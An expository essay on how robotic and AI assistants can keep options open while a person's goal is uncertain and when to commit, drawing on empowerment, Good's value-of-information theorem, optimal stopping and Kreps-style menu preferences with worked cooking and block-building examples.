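# Keeping options open for a person whose goal is uncertain, and when to stop

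## Helping someone whose goal is uncertain: the basic setting

An assistant, whether a robot, software or another person, often has to start helping before it knows what the person wants. It can only guess at the outcome the person has in mind, and whatever it does in the meantime makes some outcomes easier to reach and others harder. Roboticists, AI researchers and economists have studied versions of this problem.

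*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that shares a kitchen with a cook and cannot tell whether the cook is making fruit oatmeal or a fruit parfait. The robot could act on its best guess and put oats on the stove, which saves time if the guess is right but wastes the oats if it is wrong. It could instead cut fruit, which both dishes need, and watch what the cook reaches for. It could also ask a question like "Do you want something warm or chilled?", as the paper's system does after weighing its uncertainty against the disruption of interrupting the cook. If the cook then takes yoghurt out of the fridge, which suggests a parfait, cutting still more fruit in case the cook wanted oatmeal no longer helps much.

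In this case, it seems rational for the robot to keep several outcomes within reach while it does not know the cook's goal, and to stop once it does, because continuing would only delay the cook. People dispute whether it should stop then. An assistant is rarely certain of the goal, since a cook who reaches for yoghurt may just want a snack, and cooks change their minds halfway through. Some philosophers and economists also hold that having options is good in itself, whether or not anyone uses them. There is also an engineering problem, because some assistants pursue a measure of success that does not include the person's goal, so learning the goal does not change the measure.

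### Terms

A *goal* is the outcome a person is trying to bring about in the task at hand. It need not be a single end state. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) count "never enter the room" as a goal, and treat each goal as the set of all courses of events that satisfy it.

The *candidate goals* are the goals the assistant considers possible. Theoretical work usually assumes the assistant is given a short, finite list of them, but in a real kitchen there is no such list. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), about robots that help people control a robot arm, starts from a potentially infinite set of goals, such as opening the oven, cleaning the plate or pouring coffee. The robot must therefore first select some likely candidates and assume that the true goal is among them.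 As long as it isn't, new evidence only shifts the robot's confidence among wrong goals.

The assistant's *belief* is its probability distribution over the candidate goals. If $N$ candidates are equally likely, the assistant's uncertainty is $\log_2 N$ bits, which is one bit for two goals and two bits for four.

To *hedge* is to act so that several candidate goals stay within reach. To *commit* is to act for one candidate goal in a way that makes the others harder to reach. The difference is one of degree, and *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) measures it with a simple score. In the paper, a robot cooks with a person from a bank of 30 recipes, and an action's score is the number of still-plausible recipes it helps with. Chopping vegetables, which helps with both a salad and a stew, scores higher than a step that only the stew needs. The robot favours high-scoring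 actions. This also helps it infer the person's recipe, because nobody repeats an action in this setting. Once the robot has done the generally useful steps, most of the steps left for the person indicate which recipe they are making.

The *delay cost* is what the person loses for each round in which the assistant does not commit. The cook loses little or nothing from hedging while the robot can still cut fruit that both dishes need. The delay cost appears when these shared steps run out.

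### How one action shifts a belief

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) works through an example small enough to do by hand. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two four-block Tetris shapes, and only the person knows which. We'll use a square and an L as the two shapes, since they fit the example's conditions.

The robot cannot tell from the person's first block which shape they want, since both shapes start with a block on the table. The robot's block can also fit either shape, because each has a block on top of the first one and a block beside it. If the robot places its block on top, the person's next turn starts with a stack of two.

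Someone who wants the square has exactly one good move, a block beside the stack. Someone who wants the L needs one block beside the stack and one on top, and can place them in either order. Assume, as the robot in the example does, that the person always makes a good move and picks at random between equally good ones. Then a block beside the stack has probability 1 if the goal is the square and 1/2 if it is the L. Write $b$ for the robot's belief in the square before the move. If the person puts the block beside the stack, Bayes' rule gives the new belief as

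$$b' = \frac{1 \cdot b}{1 \cdot b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

A robot that initially gave each shape a probability of 1/2 now gives one of them 2/3. It is still unsure, but it has no moves left that serve both shapes, because the fourth block will complete one or the other.

The outcome depends on the robot's starting belief. A robot that starts with a probability of only 1/5 for the square raises it to 1/3 after the person's move, still thinks the L more likely, and finishes the L. It would also have finished the L if the person had put the block on top instead. So for any starting belief in the square below 1/3, a person who wants a square has no move that will get one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term. It commits too early because of its prior, which is useful to remember when people complain that assistants hedge for too long.

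Their remedy is to change what the robot assumes about the person. If the robot assumes that the person chooses moves partly to inform it, it can infer from a block placed beside the stack that the person wants the square, because someone who wanted the L could have made that clear by building upwards. For the class of tasks they study, a single move is then enough to identify the goal. How quickly the robot becomes certain therefore depends on its model of the person as well as on what the person does. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) points out that many goals share their opening actions, so a robot that only watches can stay uncertain for much of the task. The robot in that paper steers the person towards situations in which their next action will distinguish between the possible goals.

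### Two families of assistant

All the robots described so far infer a person's goal from what the person does or says, then act on that inference. The standard formal model is the *assistance game*, in which the person and the assistant share one measure of success, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant can hedge while it is unsure of the goal and commit when it becomes more certain, because it uses the same calculation of expected benefit to choose its actions in both cases.

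The other family of methods skips inferring the goal and tries to increase what the person is able to do. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a hallway blocked by heavy objects, where a robot can clear a path without knowing where the person is headed. They argue that goal inference breaks down when the list of candidate goals is long or omits the true one, but concede that inference does better when the list is short and correct. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) adds that people may act poorly by their own standards, may not know their goals, or may have preferences that change. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the approach to language models, with an assistant that writes the predictable parts of a text or program and leaves the less predictable decisions to the person.

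What these assistants try to increase is usually some form of *empowerment*. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, proposed it as a drive for organisms and robots that have no specific task, and borrowed the mathematics from communications engineering. Think of the world as a telephone line that runs from an agent's actions to what the agent later perceives. Empowerment is the capacity of that line, the most information, in bits, that the actions could carry:

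$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s), \qquad I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s).$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $A$ is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and $S'$ is the state it perceives afterwards. $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, so $I$ is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $S'$. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing actions, so it does not depend on what the agent intends to do.

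When each action has only one possible result, the last term is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) illustrate this in *Empowerment* with a maze of ten squares by ten. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and it looks five steps ahead. This gives $5^5 = 3{,}125$ action sequences, many of which end on the same square. Empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) in the most cramped positions to 5.52 bits (46 reachable squares) in the most open.

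An assistant in this family computes the quantity for the person, not itself. Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to the robot's other objectives, such as avoiding collisions.

The formula, though, has no place for the cook's announcement "I'm making a parfait". Empowerment is a *goal-agnostic objective*, a measure of success that does not refer to the person's actual goal. Salge and colleagues warned that a single agent that maximises empowerment will not go to the state somebody wants it to reach if that state has low empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a worse result for assistants, that a person's empowerment can be large even when every candidate goal is out of reach, because empowerment also counts influence over things that are irrelevant to all of those goals.

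Some measures in this family refer to goals more directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) replaces channel capacity with people's capability to bring about whatever conditions they might desire. The measure of this kind that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues analyse combines estimates of the person's chance of attaining each candidate goal if they tried. The assistant therefore has a list of candidate goals but no belief about which one is real, and the decision about when to commit depends on that belief.

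### Three reasons to keep options open

Arguments for hedging tend to conflate three distinct considerations: the assistant does not know the goal, the person may change the goal, and options may be valuable in themselves. These are easy to confuse partly because they can produce identical behaviour. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose among sets of options from which they will pick later, and who sometimes value a combined set above either of its parts. He showed that one can represent such people as if they were "uncertain about future tastes". But *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* gives two interpretations of this kind of preference, uncertainty about future preferences and an intrinsic preference for freedom of choice. A preference for larger sets does not by itself show which interpretation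 applies.

Of the reasons to keep options open, ignorance of the goal best fits the natural verdict, because information removes it. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, asks why unchosen options would have any value if a person's preference were fixed and known, so that one could predict the choice with certainty. On the traditional economic view, they would have none. The stopping rule is therefore to hedge until the benefit of what the assistant could still learn is smaller than the loss from delay. In the block example, suppose the robot can also sit out its last turn, so that the person places the fourth block and the shape is certain to come out right. If the robot assigns the square a probability of 2/3, finishing the square is a mistake one time in three, so sitting out is better only if a wrong shape is more than three times as bad for the person as placing a block.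 At a probability of 0.99, a wrong shape must be more than a hundred times as bad, and at certainty sitting out is never better, however bad a wrong shape would be.

An assistant that expects a person's goal to change needs a different rule, because it can be certain of the current goal and still have reason to prepare for another. Ghose and colleagues describe a mason laying bricks while a robot mixes cement and brings sand, water and buckets. The robot knows the task, but then a rainstorm stops the exterior work and the crew goes indoors to hang drywall. The crew can still use the water and buckets to rinse tools, but it doesn't need more mortar. The robot's caution should have depended on the chance of a switch before the wall was finished, multiplied by the amount of work a switch would waste, and weighed against the loss from delay. Watching the mason more closely would not have made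 rain less likely. The reason to prepare for a switch weakens as the task nears its end, or where mistakes are easy to undo. Many models rule out such switches by assumption. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, for instance, hold the goal fixed within each stretch of interaction.

Options may also have value in themselves. Foster compares Jill, a graduate who picks civil engineering from a broad array of occupations, with a Jill whose only option is civil engineering. Both end up in the same job, yet many people feel that the first Jill is better off. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, tested this intuition on 4,902 people in ten countries, who compared sets of hospitals available to two otherwise identical patients. More than 80% at least once judged a set better overall because it offered more freedom, although its best hospital was no better than the best in the other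 set. With 15 comparisons, doing so once is weak evidence of a consistent preference. But people did so in 48% of the cases where the question arose, which is still a lot for a value that standard economics sets at zero. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, denies that the value exists, arguing that five conditions it ought to satisfy contradict one another.

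If having options is valuable even when the person won't use them, learning the goal does not remove that value, and the assistant can't decide when to stop from its beliefs about the goal alone. It also needs to know how much delay this person would accept to keep alternatives they do not mean to use. It matters, too, whether options have this value only up to the moment of choice or afterwards as well. Gustafsson recounts a case from the economist Amartya Sen of two people who both starve, one because there is no food and the other because they refuse available food out of religious conviction. Sen thinks the second is better off, because they could have eaten. But the second person has already made their choice, and it is hard to see what they would gain from a helper who kept bringing meals. Jill likewise had a range of occupations open to her when she chose among them. This supports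 offering people a wide choice, but it gives much weaker support to an assistant that spends Jill's time keeping other careers open after she has settled on engineering.

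## What waiting for information is worth

When an assistant does not know a person's goal, hedging gives it time to find out. How long it should keep hedging depends on what it expects to learn and how that would change what it does. The standard measure is the *value of information*, the expected gain from learning something before acting rather than acting now.

The decision analyst Ronald Howard illustrated the idea in 1966 with a building company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company doesn't know what the work will cost or what its rivals will bid. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be any amount up to \$1 million, and the lowest rival bid any amount up to \$2 million. The company's best bid is then \$1.25 million, which brings an average profit of \$281,250. If it knew the lowest rival bid, it could bid just under that figure whenever it expected a profit,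 and its average profit would double. If it knew the exact cost instead, its average profit would rise by only about \$10,400. Although the company is very unsure of its costs, learning them is worth little because it would change the bid by at most \$250,000 up or down.

### Why free evidence does no harm on average

The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in a three-page note in 1967. He was answering the question of why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, when each is correct for the evidence it uses. Torsell (2024) finds a close forerunner of Good's answer in a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Frank Ramsey had already proved a version of the result in an unpublished note.

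Let $P(g)$ be the assistant's belief in the goal $g$, let $e$ be a possible result of looking, and let $u(a,g)$ be what the act $a$ is worth to a person whose goal is $g$. Good's theorem is the inequality

$$\sum_e \max_a \sum_g P(g)\,P(e \mid g)\,u(a,g) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e \sum_g P(g)\,P(e \mid g)\,u(a,g).$$

On the left, the assistant looks first and then picks the best act for the result it sees. On the right, it picks one act now for every possible result. An assistant that looks first can still pick that same act every time, so it cannot expect to do worse. The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this with a government that can set a different tax regime in each state, which gives its citizens at least as much total income as the best single national regime.

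The theorem is about expectations, so a particular piece of evidence can still mislead. It also rests on several assumptions, including that the evidence is free, which Ahmed and Salow take to mean that getting it uses no money or time and forgoes no opportunities. Waiting takes the person's time, so the theorem alone doesn't settle whether a helper should wait. For laboratory work, *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) states that the option to delay a commitment never has negative value before costs, but that a particular measurement can have negative value once its cost and the delay are subtracted.

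Looking must also leave the world and the available acts unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates a violation of this condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. Finally, the decision-maker must know that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner for whom this condition fails because he expects his captor to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, so he has no reason to look.

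### Two meals and one round of waiting

A helper must start cooking one of two meals for someone. The right meal is worth 10 to that person and the wrong one 2, and each round of waiting reduces that value by 1. The helper assigns probability $p$ to the more likely meal, so $p$ is at least 1/2.

If the helper starts the likelier meal now, the expected worth is $10p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 8p$. Suppose that one round of waiting would reveal the goal for certain. The helper would then make the right meal one round late, which is worth 9. Waiting is better when

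$$9 > 2 + 8p, \quad\text{or}\quad 8(1-p) > 1,$$

which holds as long as $p$ is below 0.875. The left side of the second inequality is the chance of a mistake multiplied by what the mistake costs, and the right side is the delay cost. In general, the helper should commit once its belief reaches

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{\text{delay cost}}{\text{loss from a wrong commitment}}.$$

This threshold is below 1 whenever delay carries any penalty, so the helper should stop hedging before it is certain. At $p = 0.875$ the helper will still start the wrong meal one time in eight, but the person is better off accepting that risk than waiting for the helper to eliminate it. A delay penalty of 0.1 would raise the threshold to 0.9875. With a penalty of 4 or more, the helper should never wait, even if it has no idea which meal the person wants.

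One mistake can be worse than the other. Suppose that wrongly starting the first meal still loses 8, but wrongly starting the second loses only 2, because most of its ingredients can be used in the first. The helper should then start the second meal if it gives the first a probability below 0.5, wait if that probability is between 0.5 and 0.875, and start the first meal if it is higher.

A real person seldom reveals a goal completely in one round. Suppose instead that waiting brings a single signal, such as the cook glancing at one shelf or another, and that the helper must then act. If the signal points to the right meal 80% of the time, following it produces the right meal with probability 0.8 whatever the helper believed before, so waiting is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 2 - 1 = 7.4$. Starting now is worth the same when $p = 0.675$, so the helper should not wait if $p$ is higher.

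| Belief in the likelier meal | Start it now | Wait and learn the goal | Wait for one 80% signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.65 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.70 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.80 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.90 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 |

At starting probabilities between 0.675 and 0.8, the signal could still change which meal the helper starts, but the improvement is worth less than the round it takes. At a probability of 0.7, for example, the improvement is worth 0.8. At probabilities of 0.8 and above, the signal is worth nothing. A helper that starts at 0.9 and then sees a signal for the other meal still gives the first meal a probability of 0.69, so it would start the same meal either way.

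The helper at 0.8 will still be wrong one time in five. If one round of delay would give it the full answer, it should wait, because the answer would be worth 1.6. But the available signal isn't good enough to justify the delay. A defence of an assistant that keeps hedging must therefore do more than point to the remaining doubt. It must also name something the assistant could plausibly observe that would make it act differently. Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's theorem with a similar principle, that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question, and gather information before acting only when that is a way to do so.

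### Several rounds

A helper that can wait again after each signal has a harder problem, because the value of the next signal depends on what the helper will do after it. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* traces statisticians' work on this problem to a Second World War US government research group at Columbia University, where Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis were analysts. The mathematician Abraham Wald solved it by not fixing the number of observations in advance. In Wald's (1945) *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, the investigator chooses the acceptable risks of error and then gathers cases until the evidence is strong enough. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, for two simple hypotheses, no test with the same power needs fewer observations on average.

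Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, put a price on both wrong actions and further sampling, which is the form a helper needs. At every stage, one either stops and acts or pays for another observation. Ekström and Wang (2021), in *Bayesian sequential composite hypothesis testing in discrete time*, give a modern version. In the simplest case, where only two possibilities exist, the expected loss under the best policy satisfies

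$$V(p) = \min\bigl\{\min(p,\,1-p),\;\; c + \mathbb{E}[V(p')]\bigr\}.$$

Here $p$ is the belief in one hypothesis, $p'$ is the belief after the next observation, and $c$ is the loss from making an observation, as a fraction of the loss from a wrong decision. In the two-meal example, $c$ is 1/8. The first term is the chance of a mistake if the helper stops now, and the second is the expected loss from continuing. When the helper is nearly certain, the first term is smaller than $c$, so even a perfectly accurate observation would not be worth making. The helper should continue only while $p$ is inside an interval around 1/2, and commit the first time it leaves. Mathematicians call this an *optimal stopping* problem. Economists who study irreversible investments derive similar thresholds.

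Suppose that in each round the cook gives an independent signal that is right 80% of the time. Each signal for a meal multiplies the odds on it by four, so a helper that starts at 1/2 moves to 0.8 after one signal and to 16/17, about 0.94, after two that agree. With a delay penalty of 1, being able to wait again only raises the threshold from 0.675 to about 0.686. The helper should wait for one signal and follow it.

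If each round of delay lowers the value of the outcome by 0.5, the helper should wait until one meal leads by two signals. This takes 2.9 rounds on average, and the helper makes the wrong meal one time in 17. It now keeps waiting when the probability of one meal is 0.8, although the next signal alone cannot improve its choice, because an opposing signal would only make the two meals equally likely. A second opposing signal would change its choice, and that possibility makes continuing worth 8.56, compared with 8.4 for starting the meal.

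An assistant that values signals one at a time can commit too early. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) addresses this by valuing a set of observations together. Because $m$ yes-or-no observations have $2^m$ possible combined results, the method adds up the strength of the pieces of evidence and approximates the total with a bell curve. An argument for a patient assistant must therefore consider a series of signals together, but it must also count the downside of every round of waiting.

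In the meal example the thresholds stay constant because every signal is equally informative. Ekström and Wang also study cases in which the unknown quantity can take many values and the tester only wants to know which side of a line it falls on. In a large class of these cases, the interval of beliefs in which the tester should continue shrinks over time. If the belief is still near the middle after many observations, the truth is probably close to the line, and the tester will learn little from one more observation. Similarly, if a cook's movements have fitted both dishes for twenty minutes, the robot should probably settle for less confidence than it would have required at the start.

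Companies face much the same choice when they test a product change on some of their users. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) defines a loss made up of a cost per observation, a cost for launching a change that does nothing and a cost for missing one that works. The best policy is again to stop when the strength of the evidence crosses a threshold. Schultzberg and Frånberg add that minimising expected loss is optimal only when the cost model describes the true costs well.

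This condition matters for a helper because the helper has to guess how much the person loses by waiting. Suppose the person loses 1 per round but the helper estimates the loss at 0.5. The helper then waits for a lead of two signals, and the person ends up with 6.6 on average instead of 7.4. If the helper makes the opposite mistake and acts after one signal when the person loses only 0.5 per round, the person gets 7.9 instead of 8.06. In this example, underestimating the loss from delay harms the person about five times as much as overestimating it.

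### Where the theory is weak

Philosophers have described cases where even free evidence seems to do harm. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who could learn who the villain of a crime novel is before deciding whether to read it, but would spoil the book by doing so. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee also fails in strategic settings, where a decision-maker's acts change the probabilities of the states. For example, a cook who sees the robot holding back may give up on oatmeal and settle for a parfait. Wheeler reports that the usual reply is that learning has a hidden downside in such cases, and that once this is made explicit, the problem becomes an ordinary trade-off. This reply mostly works for a helper. If waiting changes what the person does, the helper can count the damage among the downsides of delay, provided it has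 noticed the effect.

Ahmed and Salow give a harder case, in which perception is imprecise. An observer looks at an unmarked clock face whose single hand can point in 60 directions, and can place the hand only to within one step. If it points to 53, the observer learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so looking makes "even" seem likelier when the true position is odd, and "odd" seem likelier when it is even. Someone who would bet on odd or even based on what they saw does better not to look. The argument depends on the disputed premise that people can receive evidence without knowing which evidence they have received, and it treats the three positions as equally likely. A robot with a correct model of its camera's errors can avoid the problem by reasoning from how often each true position produces a given reading, but one that takes its readings at face value lacks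 this protection.

An incomplete list of candidate goals does more harm. Good's proof, as Torsell sets it out, requires hypotheses that are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, and Ahmed and Salow include "failures of imagination" among the known ways the theorem can fail. Suppose the person in the two-meal example wants soup, which is not on the helper's list, and their movements point to each of the listed meals half the time. If each round of delay subtracts 0.5 from the result, the helper waits until one meal leads by two signals, as before. Chance alone will produce that lead after four rounds on average, by which time the delay has subtracted the full 2 that the wrong meal was worth. The helper is then 94% sure of a meal the person does not want, and would have done better to start either meal at once. Waiting longer would have made the result worse, and the helper would still have calculated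 that it should wait.

Adding "something else" to the list helps only if the helper has something better to do in that case. Suppose a helper assigns probability 0.8 to the first meal, 0.1 to the second and 0.1 to "something else", and can learn the goal by waiting one round, which reduces the value of the outcome by 1. If it can only cook the two meals, the answer is useful only when the goal is the second one. Waiting then gains $8 \times 0.1 = 0.8$, which is less than 1, so the helper should commit even though its belief in the first meal is below the 0.875 threshold. If it could also leave the stove free, and that was worth 6 to somebody who wanted soup, waiting would gain 1.2 and the helper should wait. The formula for $p^*$ assumes that the helper can act on all remaining doubt. When it can't, following the formula leads to too much waiting.

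The other serious weakness is that some hedges stop the person from revealing anything. A kitchen robot that fetches both the oats and the yoghurt keeps both dishes within reach, but the cook no longer has to reach for either, and the robot loses the movement that would have told them apart. If a signal is right with probability $a$ and the helper must act after it, waiting pays only when

$$p < a - \frac{\text{delay cost}}{\text{loss from a wrong commitment}}.$$

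With the original delay cost of 1, a helper at even odds gains 1.4 by waiting for a signal that is 80% accurate. If the helper's own hedging lowers the signal's accuracy to 60%, waiting loses 0.2. Two hedges that protect the same options can therefore differ greatly in value. The robot of Ghose and colleagues favours shared cooking steps, which are the better kind of hedge because they keep the person's actions informative.

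Sometimes no signal comes, perhaps because the person is waiting to see what the helper does. A helper that treats silence as uninformative about the goal stays at a belief of 1/2. If it also expects a signal in every next round, it will wait indefinitely, because its belief about the goal never reaches the threshold for acting. It therefore also needs to estimate how likely the person is to reveal anything. From even odds, an 80% signal is worth 2.4, so if each round of delay loses 1, the helper should wait only if the chance of a signal in the next round is above 5 in 12. If it begins by treating every rate of signalling as equally likely, that chance is 1/2 and it should wait. After one silent round, the chance falls to 1/3 and the helper should start a meal.

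## The value of a larger set of choices

Information is only useful to a helper that can still act on it. If the robot has already poured the last of the milk over the oats, learning that the cook wanted a parfait doesn't help. Economists study the value of keeping options open as a choice between *menus*, or sets of options. A person first picks a menu and later picks one item from it, like someone who books a restaurant several months before a dinner.

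A diner who knows they will want fish has no reason to prefer a restaurant that serves fish and lamb to one that serves only the same fish. For someone who knows what they will want, a menu is worth as much as its best item. In *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962), the economist Tjalling Koopmans speculated about people who would give something up now to have more choice later, though he said he did not get very far. He later gave the example of a planner who builds equipment that can make many products, although more specialised equipment would be cheaper if the planner already knew what to produce.

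### Kreps's two axioms

The theory itself begins with Kreps, who turned this idea into a theorem. Write $A \succeq B$ if the person likes menu $A$ at least as much as menu $B$, and $A \sim B$ if they are indifferent. The person must be able to rank all menus consistently, and the ranking must satisfy two axioms. The first is that extra options never hurt:

$$A \supseteq B \;\Rightarrow\; A \succeq B.$$

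The second is that if some options add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing after the menu has grown:

$$A \sim A \cup B \;\Rightarrow\; A \cup C \sim A \cup B \cup C \quad \text{for every menu } C.$$

For example, if adding lamb to a menu of fish makes no difference to a diner, adding it to a menu of fish and pasta should make no difference either.

Kreps proved that, when the number of options is finite, anyone who satisfies these axioms ranks menus as if by the formula

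$$V(A) = \sum_{s \in S} \max_{b \in A} U(b, s).$$

Each $s$ is a taste the person might turn out to have, and $U(b,s)$ is what item $b$ is worth under that taste, scaled by how likely the taste is. The person expects to learn their taste before choosing, so the formula adds up the value of the best item on the menu under each taste.

Suppose a person will want oatmeal tomorrow with probability $p$, and a parfait otherwise. With the values from the two-meal example, a menu with only oatmeal is worth $2 + 8p$, and a menu with both dishes is worth 10. Adding the parfait to the oatmeal menu therefore increases its value by $8(1-p)$.

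| Menu | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oatmeal only | 6 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Parfait only | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| What the parfait adds to oatmeal | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |

At even odds, the larger menu is strictly better than either dish alone. When the only remaining possibility is that the person prefers oatmeal, the larger menu is worth exactly as much as oatmeal alone. The claim that hedging should stop once the goal is known rests on this result, since even a very small loss from delay then outweighs the value of the second dish. The amount $8(1-p)$ is also what the helper in the two-meal example could gain by learning the goal, because the second option and the information are useful only together.

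An option can stop adding value to a menu well before the person's goal is certain. Suppose toast is worth 7 to the person under either taste, while oatmeal and parfait are each worth 6 on average at even odds. Toast is then the best choice for a menu with only one item. But it adds nothing to a menu that already has both oatmeal and parfait, because under each taste one of them is better than toast. An assistant that can keep several options open therefore only needs to keep those that would be best under some taste the person might still have.

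The set of tastes a person might later have should usually shrink over time. *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice* (Kraus and Sagi, 1999) shows that when people's tastes change but their plans are consistent over time, the set bounding their possible tastes never grows. But it can stay the same size, so the passage of time alone is not a reason to commit.

### What a person's choices reveal about their tastes

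Kreps's theorem shows that people behave *as if* they had a list of possible tastes, but it does not establish that they have one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of a person who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. This person satisfies both axioms, so Kreps's formula describes them too, and more than one list of tastes fits the formula.

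With three dishes, chicken, fish and pasta, one possible list has three tastes, each of which makes a different dish worth 1 and the others 0. The sum for any menu is the number of dishes on it. Another list has three strict rankings: chicken, pasta, fish; fish, chicken, pasta; and pasta, fish, chicken. If first place is worth 2, second place 1 and last place 0, a menu with one dish is worth 3, one with two dishes 5 and one with all three 6. Under both lists, longer menus are worth more and menus of the same length are worth the same, so choices between these menus can't distinguish the two lists.

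Dekel and colleagues solve this by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu offers chicken, or a coin toss between fish and pasta, and could be extended with a coin toss between chicken and fish. Under the first list of tastes, the new toss is never better than the existing items. Under the second, a person who likes fish best and chicken second values the new toss at 1.5 and each existing item at 1, so they would want it added. Dekel and colleagues show that behaviour with menus of lotteries determines a single list of tastes, provided that each taste ranks lotteries by expected utility. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) later had to strengthen two of the axioms for some versions of the result.

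The number of tastes on the list then measures how uncertain the person is about what they will want. *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers* (Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique, 2022) applies a similar measure to menus without lotteries. In its example, Alice knows her ranking, so one ordering is enough to describe her preferences, while Bob might have either of two rankings, so describing his takes two.

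The method also helps to distinguish uncertainty from a liking for options as such. It requires people not to care whether they may also toss coins to choose between the items on a menu. Someone who valued the number of options would care, because every possible coin toss would be another option. But someone who values the range of options rather than their number could still pass the test, so it doesn't fully separate the two motives.

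Even a unique list leaves out the probabilities. In the breakfast example, the contribution of 5 from the taste for parfait could be a probability of 1/2 times a value of 10, or 1/4 times 20. An assistant that sees a person pay to keep parfait available can't tell whether they expect to want it or would be very disappointed to miss it. Ahn and Sarver (2013) show that an observer can separate probability from value by also seeing what the person later picks from the menu.

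They also describe people who overlook some of their own future tastes. Such oversights are one of the better arguments for continuing to hedge after a person has stated a goal. If a cook asks for oatmeal every evening but takes a parfait one morning in ten, the parfait is worth 0.8 to them by Kreps's formula, even if they say they will never want it. The assistant needs a record of such mornings to make this argument, and the 0.8 still has to exceed the loss from delay.

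A different objection is that people may know their list of tastes is incomplete. *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2012) describes an argument by Larry Epstein and co-authors that such people may be unable to assign a single probability to each taste. In one of their models, the person considers a range of probabilities and evaluates each menu by the worst of them. If the probability of wanting oatmeal could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, a menu with only oatmeal is worth 8.4 to this person and the second dish adds 1.6, as if the probability were 0.8. This caution prolongs hedging, but the second dish still adds nothing if the range narrows to 1.

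Their other model gives less reason to commit, because the person expects to still be partly unsure of their preferences when they choose from the menu. They may never narrow their possible tastes to one, and may want to hedge even in their final choice.

### When a smaller menu is better

Kreps's first axiom, that extra options never hurt, is false for people who avoid temptation by removing options, such as those who don't keep biscuits in the house. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes a person who in the morning wants a vegetarian lunch but knows they will crave a hamburger by noon. This person would rather go to a vegetarian restaurant than to one that serves both, even if they would resist the hamburger, because resisting is unpleasant.

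Gul and Pesendorfer replace Kreps's axiom with one they call set betweenness: if $A \succeq B$, then $A \succeq A \cup B \succeq B$. Together with standard conditions on lotteries, this gives the value of a menu as

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y),$$

where $u$ is what an item is worth when it is the only one available and $v$ is how tempting it is. Let the vegetarian meal have $u = 10$ and $v = 0$, and the hamburger $u = 4$ and $v = 3$. The vegetarian meal alone is worth 10 and the hamburger alone 4. With both on the menu, the person eats the vegetarian meal, since 10 is more than $4 + 3$, but the menu is worth only $10 - 3 = 7$. If the temptation rises to 8, they eat the hamburger and the menu is worth 4.

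The person in this example knows exactly what they want to eat. In Kreps's model, an extra option is worthless to someone who knows their goal, but here it has a value of −3 or −6, which strengthens the case for committing. Some temptations are worse than set betweenness allows. Dekel and colleagues imagine two menus that share a healthy snack, one adding a sweet snack and the other a salty one. Someone who might crave either sweet or salty food could find the combined menu worse than either menu alone. The lottery approach can represent this person's preferences because it lets some future tastes count against a menu. It can also identify which tastes make the person want flexibility and which make them want to be held to a plan.

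Gul and Pesendorfer's diner picks the vegetarian restaurant themselves, so the example does not justify an assistant removing temptations whenever it detects them. A robot that hides the biscuits because it has guessed that someone is on a diet makes that choice for them, and its guess may be wrong.

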